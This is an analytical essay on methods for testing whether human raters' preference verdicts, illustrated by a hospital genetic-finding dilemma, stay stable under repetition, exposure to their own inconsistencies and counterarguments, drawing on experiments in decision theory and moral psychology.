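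The experimenter also has to make sure the wordings are equivalent. "Should the hospital tell him?" and "Should the hospital hide the result from him?" present the same choice, but "hide" suggests something shameful. People who will not take part in the test can check the wordings beforehand for differences in meaning.

### Labels with no preference behind them

Using the error rate e assumes that the rater has a view that an answer can misreport. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some preference labels express no settled preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse found that people's answers to some political questions hardly correlated with their own answers at another time. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Other people weigh real considerations but form a preference on the spot from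 whatever comes to mind, and may form a different one next time.

In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings, "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to be a label without a preference. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They think this person formed a preference on the spot each time, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. They sorted 44 such cases and classed 57% as labels without a preference.

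The 57% figure covers only 44 repeats that the researchers selected because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so it isn't the share of all preference labels that are empty. The sorting also depended largely on content, since a label counted as empty if the exchange gave people nothing to have a preference about. Unsurprisingly, all the inconsistent ratings of generic content fell into that category.

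A few repetitions can show that an answer is unreliable, but not why. Raters asked twice would give the same verdict on 68% of questions if every verdict had an error rate of 0.20. They would also do so if they had firm views on 36% of the questions and tossed a coin on the rest. A third round wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because 52% of questions would get the same verdict all three times in either case. More rounds would: after ten, 11% of questions would have the same verdict every time under the first explanation and 36% under the second. Even then, a rater who answers at random may have strong but evenly balanced reasons on both sides, rather than not care.

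Consistency is also weak evidence that a rater has a preference about what the experimenter meant to measure. A rater who always picks the longer answer will agree with herself perfectly. So will a rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative when the experimenter meant supportive, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that no consistency check can detect this misunderstanding.

Discarding inconsistent raters can change the result. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's classification of 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. Part of this pattern could arise because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict herself. It would be safer to report the results with and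 without these raters, and to let people say at the start that they have no view.

Many raters will have no prior view on the hospital question because they have never thought about unrequested genetic findings. For these raters, e measures how often they depart from the conclusion they usually reach when asked.

### How long to wait

Raters may remember their answers if the delay is short, but a longer delay gives them more time to change. In the kidney sessions, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that two models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). Some participants came to rely on fewer details about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

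The tastes of people who rate AI answers may also change because many of them use AI between sessions. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI system became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made the later choice immediately, so the shift may not last, but a rater who talks to a chatbot every day for a month could well return with different tastes.

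Even changes over months need not be random. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts at much the same places but labeled the parts differently, often using a similar sequence of labels shifted by one position. The formula for e assumes that errors are independent, so it would not describe such a reader accurately.

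No delay suits every study, but a week or two is a reasonable default for a question as memorable as the patient's. Benjamin and colleagues brought their raters back after two to four weeks. If resources allow, the experimenter should split raters at random between several delays, such as an hour, a week and a month. If the reversal rate is higher at a week than at an hour and then levels off, this suggests that raters have forgotten their first answers and that the remaining reversals are mostly noise. If the rate keeps rising, some raters are probably changing their minds.

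### Learning what happened

A rater may also learn something new during the delay. Suppose the hospital tells the man, and his first examination finds a cancer early enough to cure. A rater who had chosen B hears about this and switches to A. Asking her again with this hindsight is a different test from asking again after a delay alone, because she now knows something that nobody could have known when the doctor had to decide. Gilboa's criterion excludes this kind of regret.

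A rater can still learn something from an outcome that she could have considered earlier. If she hears that the man's sister got tested as a result, she may realise that she had forgotten his relatives. To separate this kind of reminder from the influence of the outcome itself, an experimenter can include the point about relatives on the fact sheet from the start, then tell a random half of the raters that the examinations found a cancer and the other half that the man worried for thirty years and never fell ill. If the first half choose A more often than the second, the outcome itself has influenced their verdicts.

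In a plain delay test, raters should not learn any outcome between sessions, which is easy to arrange if the patient is invented. Experimenters can't prevent relevant events in a rater's life, such as a cousin's diagnosis, but they can ask about them at the second session.

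## Giving raters time and showing them their own inconsistencies

Suppose a rater chooses A when the fact sheet states that 40% of carriers fall ill, and B when it states that 60% stay well. The experimenter can see the conflict, but the rater may not notice it. In the next probe, the experimenter gives her time to reconsider and may show her both verdicts, but offers no argument for either answer. If she then changes one of them, the change came from her own thinking or from her guess about what the experimenter wanted.

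Most of the evidence comes from economists who study choices between gambles. Expected utility theory, which Allais's prudent people violate, sets exact conditions, called axioms, for which choices are consistent with each other. Economists can therefore identify an inconsistency without knowing which choice is right. Anyone who tests raters on the hospital question also has to look for inconsistencies without knowing the right answer.

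### Another look and written reasons

The simplest method is to show people their earlier answers and let them make changes. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews an experiment in which Breig and Feldman had people make 25 risky choices twice and then revise some of them. A score for consistency with expected utility theory rose from 0.676 to 0.761, out of a maximum of 1. That is only about a quarter of the possible improvement, but people could revise only some of their choices.

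Asking for written reasons demands more thought. Miller and Fagley gave people a choice between two risky options, described as either lives saved or lives lost. The wording affected people's choices, except when they had to write down their reasons first. In three experiments, Sieck and Yates found that writing reasons reduced the effect of wording but did not remove it. Neither team analysed the reasons, so it is unclear how writing them weakened the effect.

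Writing can also make judgments worse. Benjamin and colleagues cite evidence that having to justify an answer helps with classroom mathematics but can worsen performance on insight puzzles and on decisions that depend on feeling. A rater who has to write about the patient may give more weight to survival figures, which are easy to put into words, than to a sense that the hospital would be intruding.

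A person who reasons alone may also look mainly for support for what she already thinks. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, some participants spent seven minutes writing about a policy, including what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others discussed the same points with an AI system that asked questions and was instructed to stay neutral. Those who talked to the AI system changed their opinions during the reflection, but those who wrote alone did so only after the later group discussion. A rater who keeps her verdict after a few minutes of writing alone may therefore have spent that time defending it.

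### Two answers on one screen

Benjamin and colleagues wanted people to notice their own inconsistencies. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement. At 35, an investor chooses between a safe investment and stocks. If she chooses stocks, then at 50, after they have risen or fallen, she chooses again between a safe and a risky option. The students made 37 choices of this kind, with the same options described in seven ways. Of the 275 students the team invited back, 237 returned two to four weeks later and repeated the whole procedure.

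The table gives the seven axioms in plain words. The percentages are the share of possible violations that returning students committed at the start of their first visit and at the end of their second.

| Axiom | Example | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background is irrelevant | At 50, she chooses the same way whether or not the screen also shows what could have happened to her stocks but didn't. | 12.9% | 3.8% |
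| Advance decisions match later ones | What she decides in advance to do if her stocks fall is what she would choose once they had fallen. | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Rejected options are irrelevant | Her choice at 50 doesn't depend on whether she turned down a safe investment at 35. | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Steps match whole plans | She ends up with the same plan whether she builds it step by step or picks it from two complete plans. | 24.1% | 11.0% |
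| Plans match their odds | She chooses the same way whether the screen shows her decisions or only the chances that result from them. | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| Combined odds | She treats two coin tosses that must both land heads like a single 25% chance. | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Transitivity | If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z. | 38.1% | 5.3% |

After the initial choices, the computer showed each student every pair of her choices that violated one of the first six axioms. She then said whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. If she thought the choices should match, she could keep whichever she preferred. She could also change her mind and leave both alone, or swap both. For violations of transitivity, she could rank the options or decline to. The computer then repeated the process with any violations that remained.

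The computer also showed her a random quarter of the pairs that were already consistent and asked the same question. These pairs served as a placebo, since she had no inconsistency to resolve. The returning students revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and 1.9% of the placebo pairs. Asking someone to reconsider therefore has little effect by itself. Across the first six axioms, the share of inconsistent pairs fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end.

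But the placebo pairs don't rule out experimenter demand, the tendency of participants to do what they think the experimenter wants. A student who thinks the experimenter wants consistent answers will change an inconsistent pair and leave a consistent one alone, which would produce the same gap between 46.0% and 1.9%. Benjamin and colleagues noticed that they had given hints. The screen told students that they had chosen one option "but" had chosen the other elsewhere, and the matching options had the same letters in both descriptions. They recommend writing "and" instead and trying different letters. A future experiment could also give matching letters to options that differ, to see whether people line up the letters regardless, or invite people to change a revised answer back.

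The students attributed fewer than 1% of their revisions to what they thought the experimenters wanted, which is a little reassuring, though people may not notice or admit this motive. They described 46% of the revisions as correcting a mistake. For another 38%, they chose the explanation that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both explanations as support for the axioms, but the two mean different things for a test of reflective stability. A student who gives the second explanation is not saying that she held the new preference all along, and other questions might have changed her preference differently.

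### Tidying up or settling on a view

People can become more consistent without discovering what they think. Imagine 100 raters who all choose A under one wording of the hospital question and B under the other. The experimenter shows them the conflict, and each tosses a coin to decide which verdict to keep, which makes all 100 consistent. Two weeks later, they all give their original pair of answers again and toss again. All 100 are consistent again, but only about 50 keep the same verdict as the first time.

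Comparing the final verdicts from two visits can expose this kind of tidying. In the imagined case, the raters answered each wording the same way both times, so tidying by coin toss lowers agreement between visits from 100% to 50%. If their inconsistencies had come from random slips instead, the coin toss would have left agreement unchanged on average. Random tidying can't be expected to raise agreement in either case.

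Among the returning students, agreement between the two visits rose from 68.1% for their initial choices to 72.2% for their final choices, compared with 49.2% for random answers. This increase is too large to put down to chance, so the students were not merely resolving their inconsistencies at random. But it is small. Each student revised roughly seven inconsistent pairs over the two visits. If every revision had turned a mismatch between visits into a match, agreement would have risen by about 19 percentage points instead of four.

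Some of the mismatches were reasonable, because most students faced different sums of money on their second visit. Among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. By the earlier formula, which assumes a settled view and independent errors, the error rate e fell from about 0.16 to 0.13.

Agreement can also rise without people having reached a settled view. Someone who resolves every conflict by choosing the riskier option will give the same answers on both visits, and the students' revisions did lean towards risk. Benjamin and colleagues looked for several simple rules of this kind and found little support for them.

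Inconsistency was 11.0% at the end of the first visit, rose to 15.1% by the start of the second, and fell to 8.4% by its end. But even students who faced new sums began the second visit more consistent than they had begun the first, so they can't just have remembered their answers. Benjamin and colleagues think they had learned to try harder to avoid inconsistencies. A rater who learned the same thing could give more consistent verdicts without getting any closer to a view about the patient.

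### The axiom that people kept violating

The share of violations stayed at about 14% for only one axiom, which the team calls Irrelevance of Counterfactual Choices. Suppose an investor could have had a guaranteed $100,000 a year in retirement, but chose stocks, and they fell. She can now take $72,000 a year or gamble on an equal chance of $108,000 or $52,000. According to the axiom, she should choose as if the $100,000 had never been available. But she may compare both options with the $100,000 she gave up, and gamble because only the $108,000 is more than that.

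The data don't fit this explanation, although it is plausible. Benjamin and colleagues worked out that people should take more risks if they measure outcomes against a sure sum they have given up, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder. Students who kept this inconsistency defended it by saying that the situations were different in 56% of cases, about the same rate as for all the axioms together. The violations may reflect a considered view that some people hold for various reasons, or a difference that they found hard to think about.

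Raters may face the same issue. Someone might think the hospital should tell the patient if it had no chance to ask him in advance what he wanted to know, but should stay silent if it could have asked and didn't bother. An experimenter who thinks only the consequences for the patient matter would record these judgments as inconsistent, though the rater may have a good reason to treat the cases differently.

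### Asking people which rules they want to follow

The retirement experiment did not present the axioms to students as general rules. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Participants could either have a rule applied to choices between gambles or choose for themselves, and this decision could affect their pay. They then made 33 choices between gambles. The researchers had selected many of these because people often violate the axioms in them.

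On average, about 85% of participants selected each axiom. To check that they weren't accepting any rule an experimenter offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck included six control axioms, each the opposite of a real one. Under the control for transitivity, for instance, someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should choose Z over X. Participants selected the control axioms only about 10% of the time. But those who had selected a real axiom were no better at following it. They violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

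The researchers then offered what they call neutral reconciliation. A participant saw the rule she had selected next to the choices that conflicted with it. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was, and the screen did not suggest that any of these was correct. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of 468 violations, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict standing in 37%. (In the remaining 3%, they made other changes.) The results differed greatly between axioms:

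| Axiom | Example | Changed choices | Dropped axiom | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Someone who picks soup over salad does so every time. | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Someone who picks soup from soup, salad and pasta also picks it from soup and salad. | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers soup to salad and salad to pasta prefers soup to pasta. | 66% | 5% | 17% |
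| Branch independence | A coin toss brings soup or salad on heads, and pasta on tails. Her choice between soup and salad stays the same if tails brings bread instead. | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Someone who prefers soup to salad prefers a coin toss between soup and pasta to one between salad and pasta. | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | Someone prefers a 60% chance of $10 to a 50% chance of $10. | 29% | 21% | 49% |

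People who had selected a control axiom and then violated it were more likely to drop the rule (35%) than to change their choices (20%), which is good evidence that they weren't just obeying whatever rule was on the screen. The evidence is weaker for the more complicated axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the experiment online with 500 people, using only the independence axiom. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31%. For that axiom, an experimenter can't take a revised choice as a sign that someone has recognised a mistake.

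The conflicts that people left unresolved are hard to interpret, because people may have thought the rule had exceptions, failed to understand the conflict, or grown tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be chance. In a version where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, the share rose from 33% to 65%. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out placebo revisions because they feared this sort of fatigue. An experimenter working with raters could include the placebos and shorten the rest of the session.

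### Violations that people stood by

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed this design and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their main analysis covers 237 people in Bonn and four axioms. They counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up accepting the axiom and following it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. About a quarter of the 948 person-axiom pairs fell into one of these two categories, and 70% of those were intentional.

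Several of their changes made it easier to reject an axiom. They left out the control axioms, whose presence may have made the real ones look more sensible by comparison. They called an axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule, and they told participants which option the assistant would have picked but didn't call the participants' choices inconsistent. Participants saw all their choices relating to an axiom together, including those that already fitted it, which served as placebos in the revision stage. Average initial acceptance of the axioms was only 61%.

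The team also chose gambles that could give people a reason to violate an axiom. In one example, a random draw determines what both gambles pay. The first offers a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9, and the second a 20% chance of €30 and a 38% chance of €9. The first has better odds, but in one draw out of five it pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who wants to avoid regretting that outcome may choose the second. The main display showed what each gamble would pay for every draw.

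Herweg and colleagues tested two of the possible explanations. When they gave another 112 people the plainer display from the earlier experiment, nobody violated stochastic dominance, but the intentional share for the other axioms hardly changed. Which people they counted mattered much more. Nielsen and Rehbeck had offered revisions only to people who had selected an axiom and then violated it. When Herweg and colleagues likewise restricted their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom.

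This shows how much the result depends on people who never accepted the axiom, who account for 118 of the 167 intentional violations. Many of them may have rejected the principle, but some may have declined to let an assistant choose for them just because they like to choose for themselves. If such a person then violates the axiom by mistake and leaves her answers alone because she is tired, the researchers will count the mistake as intentional. The results from the 112 people with the plainer display suggest that this happened. For them, the test of the consistency axiom amounted to answering the same question twice, and 27% contradicted themselves in at least one of two such tests. Among those who ended in one of the two clear categories, 71% counted as violating the axiom intentionally, though it is hard to see what reason they had to answer the same question in two ways.

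The restriction doesn't remove the whole difference between the experiments. Among people who had accepted transitivity and ended in one of the two clear categories, 43% of violations were intentional in Bonn. The closest comparison from Nielsen and Rehbeck is the share of clear resolutions in which people dropped the axiom, which was about 7%. For stochastic dominance the difference runs the other way, with 13% in Bonn and 42% in the earlier experiment. Nielsen and Rehbeck also used "consistency" to mean giving the same answer to the same question, whereas Herweg and colleagues used it to mean treating two gambles with the same odds alike, even if they paid out on different draws. The Bonn experiment changed the wording, left out the control axioms and grouped the revisions all at once, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

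A replication supports a narrower version of the original finding. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found that people treat violations as mistakes only for the independence of irrelevant alternatives and for transitivity. They suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a more demanding axiom even when someone points it out. That explanation is plausible for independence, but less so for consistency, which is hardly demanding. The original data contained only seven violations of consistency's control axiom for comparison, so the original experiment may have been too small to show a difference.

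Raters should therefore have to explain the conflict in their own words before deciding what to do about it, as they would with a counterargument.

### Reconsidering moral cases

Unlike these experiments, the one in *Fallible but improvable* (2026) concerned moral judgments. In the main study, 1,313 participants used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, and then judged them again in one of three settings. One group saw the cases separately, as before. Another saw both cases of a pair on one screen. A third also saw their own earlier answers and had to say whether these were consistent.

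In the first round, participants answered the two cases differently in 62% of pairs. The table shows what happened to those pairs in the second round.

| Setting | Fully resolved | Reduced, including resolved | Unchanged | Increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases shown separately again | 38% | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| Both cases on one screen | 52% | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| One screen, plus own answers and a question about consistency | 51% | 66% | 29% | 5% |

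Part of the improvement in this table would have happened without any reflection. If a rater gave 2 to one case and 5 to the other partly through noise, her next two answers will probably be closer together. Pairs that began with equal answers can become unequal for the same reason, but the table leaves them out. A fairer measure adds up the differences across all five pairs, including those that began equal. Among people who saw the cases separately both times, this total fell from 5.11 to 3.68 points, so they became more consistent even without help noticing the conflict.

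Seeing the cases together helped more. Participants reduced their totals by an average of 38% when both cases were on one screen, compared with 23% when the cases appeared separately. Asking participants directly about their consistency raised the average reduction to 48%, but that increase could be due to chance. Participants who admitted being inconsistent were more likely to reduce the inconsistency, but some left it unchanged, and others reduced it without admitting it.

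This suggests a way to limit experimenter demand. Most of the benefit came from putting the two cases next to each other, so an experimenter can do that without telling the rater that she has contradicted herself. He could also ask her about someone else's answers first. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, found that people recognise inconsistency more readily in others. If the rater judges that another person's answers to the two wordings should match, she commits to a standard before she knows that it applies to her.

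The participants made both sets of judgments in one short online session, so the experiment can't show whether they were settling on a view. In the hospital case, the experimenter would need to bring the raters back after two weeks, give them both wordings separately again, and compare the new verdicts with the ones they chose to keep. He would also need to retest raters who never saw their verdicts side by side. If the first group's verdicts match no more often across the two visits than the second group's, seeing the conflict only led raters to make their answers consistent at the time, without settling their views.

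## Exposing verdicts to counterarguments

The experimenter records a rater's verdict, shows her the best case he can find for the other answer, and asks the question again. This pushes her toward a particular answer, whereas showing her two of her own conflicting verdicts doesn't tell her which one to keep. If she chose A, she might read that the man agreed to a test for one purpose, that he can never go back to not knowing, and that he may spend decades worrying about a cancer he never gets. If she chose B, she might read that the hospital would tell him if he had come in with stomach pains and the laboratory had found the same variant, and that the variant is just as dangerous to a man who came in about his hearing.

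The case for A describes a similar situation and relies on the rater to judge both the same way, but adds no facts about the patient. Such arguments can be powerful, and one changed the statistician Leonard Savage's mind about his own choices.

### Savage's change of mind

In May 1952 Savage presented his axioms for expected utility theory at a conference in Paris. Over lunch, Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices between imaginary gambles, and Savage's answers violated one of the axioms. The gambles resemble the ones in francs described earlier. Savage later set them out as a lottery with 100 tickets:

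| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

At lunch Savage had preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. With the tickets in front of him, he reasoned that he could ignore tickets 12 to 100, because if one of them came up, both gambles in a pair would have the same result. Both pairs then offer the same choice, between a certain $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He found that he preferred the certain sum, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He was relying on the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them.

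Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, accept that Savage reasoned his way to the new preference, but they can't find an error in his original one. He chose Gamble 4 while thinking about the gambles under one description and later approved of another, but he had not miscalculated or overlooked a prize. Someone else could follow every step of his reasoning, notice the same contradiction, and keep Gamble 4. Savage admitted that he still felt drawn to it.

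Dietrich and colleagues also ask what would stop a person's old preference from returning when she goes back to the original description. An experimenter can test this by asking the hospital question twice after the counterargument, once in its original wording and once in the terms of the argument. If a rater chooses A only while she is thinking about stomach pains, she has not settled on A.

### Dr S and Dr A

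In 1974 Slovic and Tversky tested Savage's argument on 29 people who had no theory to defend, using hypothetical choices. At first 59% of them chose as Savage had at lunch, violating the sure-thing principle. They then read an argument for the principle, attributed to a fictional Dr S. The others read an argument for Allais's choices, attributed to a fictional Dr A. Everyone then chose again. Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive than Dr S's.

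In an earlier experiment, MacCrimmon had discussed the axioms with business executives in person, and many had come to accept them. Slovic and Tversky suspected that the discussion had pressured the executives to agree, so they kept the arguments on paper.

They also ran a version in which 39 other people rated both arguments before making any choice. The ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, but the choices mostly followed the sure-thing principle. A rater may rate the argument for B higher and still choose A, so experimenters have to ask for the verdict as well as the ratings.

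### The test with 147 people and real money

Twenty-nine people are too few to support a strong conclusion. In 2024 two economists at the University of Osnabrück published a larger test in which 147 people played for real money. Each person made 30 choices between gambles, including two modelled on Allais's. In each of those two, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever gamble the person took, so under the sure-thing principle she should take the safer gamble both times or the riskier one both times.

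The computer then showed each participant how she had made these two choices and gave her an argument against them. People who had broken the principle read Savage's case for it, and people who had obeyed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Everyone then made the two choices again. At the end, the computer picked one of each person's 32 choices at random and paid her whatever her chosen gamble produced. The average payment was €13.05, including €5 for taking part.

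| | Obeyed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed it at first | 54 | 33 | 87 |
| Broke it at first | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Total | 86 | 61 | 147 |

Sixty people broke the principle before reading an argument and 61 did afterwards, about 41% both times. The total barely changed because the 65 people (44%) who switched between breaking and obeying the principle were split almost evenly between the two directions. The survival rate was therefore only 56%. Even that may be too high, because a person who took the safer gamble twice and then the riskier gamble twice counts as having obeyed the principle throughout.

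The same thing could happen with the hospital question, so the developer needs to know how many raters switched from A to B and how many from B to A, as well as the share who chose A each time.

### Persuasion, noise or compliance

All 147 people read an argument, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have changed sides anyway. Noise might account for most of the table. As with simple repetition, random errors should move about as many people one way as the other, and here 33 moved one way and 32 the other. By the earlier formula, a survival rate of 56% implies an error rate of 0.33. Whether someone obeys the principle depends on two choices, and a slip in either one changes the result, so a slip rate of 0.21 per choice would be enough to produce that error rate (2 × 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.33). For comparison, people who compared AI answers three days apart had an estimated error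 rate of 0.20.

The arguments did, however, affect how people broke the principle. People can break it either by taking the safer gamble in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, a pattern Allais defended, or by doing the reverse, which has no known defence. The two patterns were about equally common at first, but afterwards 50 people followed Allais's pattern and only 11 the reverse. Of the 33 who abandoned the principle, 31 adopted the pattern they had just read a case for. If they had been making random errors, they should have split roughly evenly between the two.

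The people who switched may have just wanted to oblige the experimenters. The economists reply that people who go along with whatever they read should switch equally often whichever argument they get. But 31 of the 87 who read Allais's case adopted his pattern (35.6%), while 32 of the 60 who read Savage's case switched to the principle (53.3%). A gap this large would be unlikely if the true rates were equal.

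Unequal rates of switching between verdicts are weaker evidence against compliance than they seem. If equal numbers of people switch in each direction at random, the smaller group loses a larger share of its members, so the rates would differ even if the arguments had no effect. People may also comply more readily with an argument that sounds more authoritative.

The gap also arises because half of the 32 people who went over to the principle had started with the reverse pattern, and many of them may simply have recognised a mistake. The other 16 had started with Allais's pattern. The published counts imply that between 33 and 42 people started that way, so Savage's case persuaded between 38% and 48% of them, which is not far from the 36% whom Allais's case persuaded. The economists conclude that Allais's argument was systematically more persuasive, because it gained 31 people from the principle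 and lost 16 to it. But more than twice as many people had started with the principle as with Allais's pattern.

An earlier experiment by one of the two economists is better evidence. Some participants read only the argument against their choices, while others read the arguments for both sides. The two groups were about equally likely to switch. If people had merely been following the only advice on the screen, a defence of their original choices should have kept some of the second group from switching.

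Real payments also give people a reason to choose what they want, but that reason was weak here because each choice had a one in 32 chance of counting. Raters who judge the hospital question have no money at stake, so an experimenter should worry more about compliance than these economists needed to.

Some psychologists have hoped that the way people change their judgments after an explanation could show which principle is right, because they expect people to accept a sound principle more readily the better they understand it. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, saw little evidence that anyone could use this idea to decide between rival theories. The Osnabrück experiment illustrates the difficulty, because explanation led some people to switch to each side.

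### One side or both

An experimenter can show a rater only the case against her verdict, as in Osnabrück, or the cases for both answers. The one-sided version is the harsher test. A rater who chose A because she felt that people should know about dangers to their health has to weigh that feeling against a polished written argument, and she may switch because she can't put her own reasons into words. She may also take the argument as a hint that her answer was wrong.

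Showing both cases reduces these problems and gives everyone the same material to read. But it also gives a rater reasons for A that she never had. If she then keeps A, the experimenter can't tell whether her original verdict was robust or the new reasons strengthened it. Since the two versions test different things, he should assign raters to them at random and report both survival rates. If far more people switch after the one-sided version, some verdicts survive counterarguments only when raters are also shown arguments in their favor.

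The one-sided version also gives different texts to raters who start with A and raters who start with B, so a difference in how often their verdicts survive may reflect the writing. If 80% of A verdicts survive and 60% of B verdicts do, people may hold A more firmly, or the case for A may be better written than the case for B. The Osnabrück results suggest how much the supply of arguments can matter. People left the pattern that nobody defended, and they didn't return to it because no one had given them a reason to.

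### How many arguments, and who writes them

A verdict that survives one counterargument may be reversed by the next, so an experimenter learns little from testing it against a single mediocre essay. It is better to search for strong arguments first. The experimenter might collect twenty, show each to 50 people who will take no further part, and keep the one that causes the most reversals. He should then measure its effect again on new raters, because chance tends to inflate the winning argument's first result. If each of the twenty would change 30% of verdicts in the long run, the one that did best in samples of 50 would appear to change about 42%.

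Such a search finds the argument that works best on the average rater, but that argument may fail to persuade some people whom a different one would have persuaded. The researcher could show each rater several arguments in turn, but noise accumulates over repeated answers, so the comparison group has to answer the question just as many times.

The experimenter is a poor choice to write the cases for A and B, since he usually has an opinion about the patient and will find one case easier to write. People who hold a view tend to know the best reasons for it, so he could ask a geneticist who reports secondary findings to write the case for A, and one who refuses to look for them to write the case for B. Other supporters of each answer can then say whether the text represents their reasons fairly. He should also attribute the two texts in the same way, as Slovic and Tversky did when they gave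 both of their invented authors the title of doctor. A rater who read "leading specialists" on one side and "some critics" on the other would be responding partly to the labels.

The texts should be about equally long and, like any other probe, add nothing to the fact sheet.

### Strong arguments and weak ones

Even when counterarguments are carefully written, a rater may reverse a verdict simply because an argument was presented. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by also testing a deliberately weak argument. Suppose 10% of raters reverse when the experimenter repeats the question, 22% after a weak counterargument and 25% after a strong one. The strong argument raises reversals by 15 percentage points over repetition, but the weak one raises them by 12, so only three points depend on the argument's quality.

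People may need time to tell a strong argument from a weak one. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene had participants judge a story of consensual incest between adult siblings, which people tend to condemn strongly even when someone argues with them. Participants read either a strong or a weak defence of the siblings. The strong defence was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among those who had extra time to deliberate. This would matter for probe design, because it implies that raters who answer in a hurry respond the same way to good and bad arguments.

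The finding has not held up well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which has the same main title as the original study, reports two preregistered replications with Czech students. Students had either no time or two minutes to reflect on the argument. Among the 347 in the first replication, neither the time nor the strength of the argument made a detectable difference. Among the 717 in the second, the strong argument did better, but the effect was very small and two minutes of reflection did not increase it. Both samples were considerably larger than the original. The replicators conclude that the effect of time either doesn't exist or depends on the setting or the people.

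Two minutes is short, and views on incest may be unusually hard to change. More time might help with more patient raters and a less charged question, but an experimenter can't assume it will. He needs to give some of his own raters the weak argument and others the strong one, allow a short time to think in some cases and a long time in others, and check whether the raters can tell the arguments apart. If they can't, a high survival rate against the strong argument means little, because their verdicts would have survived the weak one just as well.

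### When an AI system writes the case

People can write good counterarguments to verdicts on a few questions, but developers collect far more verdicts than that. A language model can produce a case against any of them within seconds. It can also reply to the rater's own reasons, which an essay written in advance cannot do.

Counterarguments can change people's verdicts. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) tested younger and older adults on two dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge dilemma, someone can save the five only by pushing a man into the trolley's path. After reading a counterargument written by a language model, 32% of participants reversed their verdict on the switch and 37% on the footbridge. The researchers had expected more reversals on the switch, because people are thought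 to judge that case with less emotion.

The researchers argue that these figures are substantial because people typically give other people's advice a weight of only 20% to 30%. But that weight measures how far a person moves towards the advice, so it can't be compared with the share of people who reverse. A more useful comparison is how often people reverse without seeing a counterargument. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest, which presented no arguments, about 14% of ratings of similar dilemmas crossed the midpoint. The scales and delays differ, so the comparison is rough, but noise alone probably doesn't explain why a third of people reversed.

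A conversation may have more influence than a single text. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) notes that a language model can adapt its examples and counterarguments to a person's doubts as she raises them. It also gives a reason to expect less influence on moral questions, where people often respond to feeling and trust, and may not think a machine can feel or deserves trust. A verdict that survives an AI system's arguments may therefore not survive a person's. For example, a rater who keeps her verdict after arguing with a chatbot might still change it after hearing a man describe learning too late that he had cancer.

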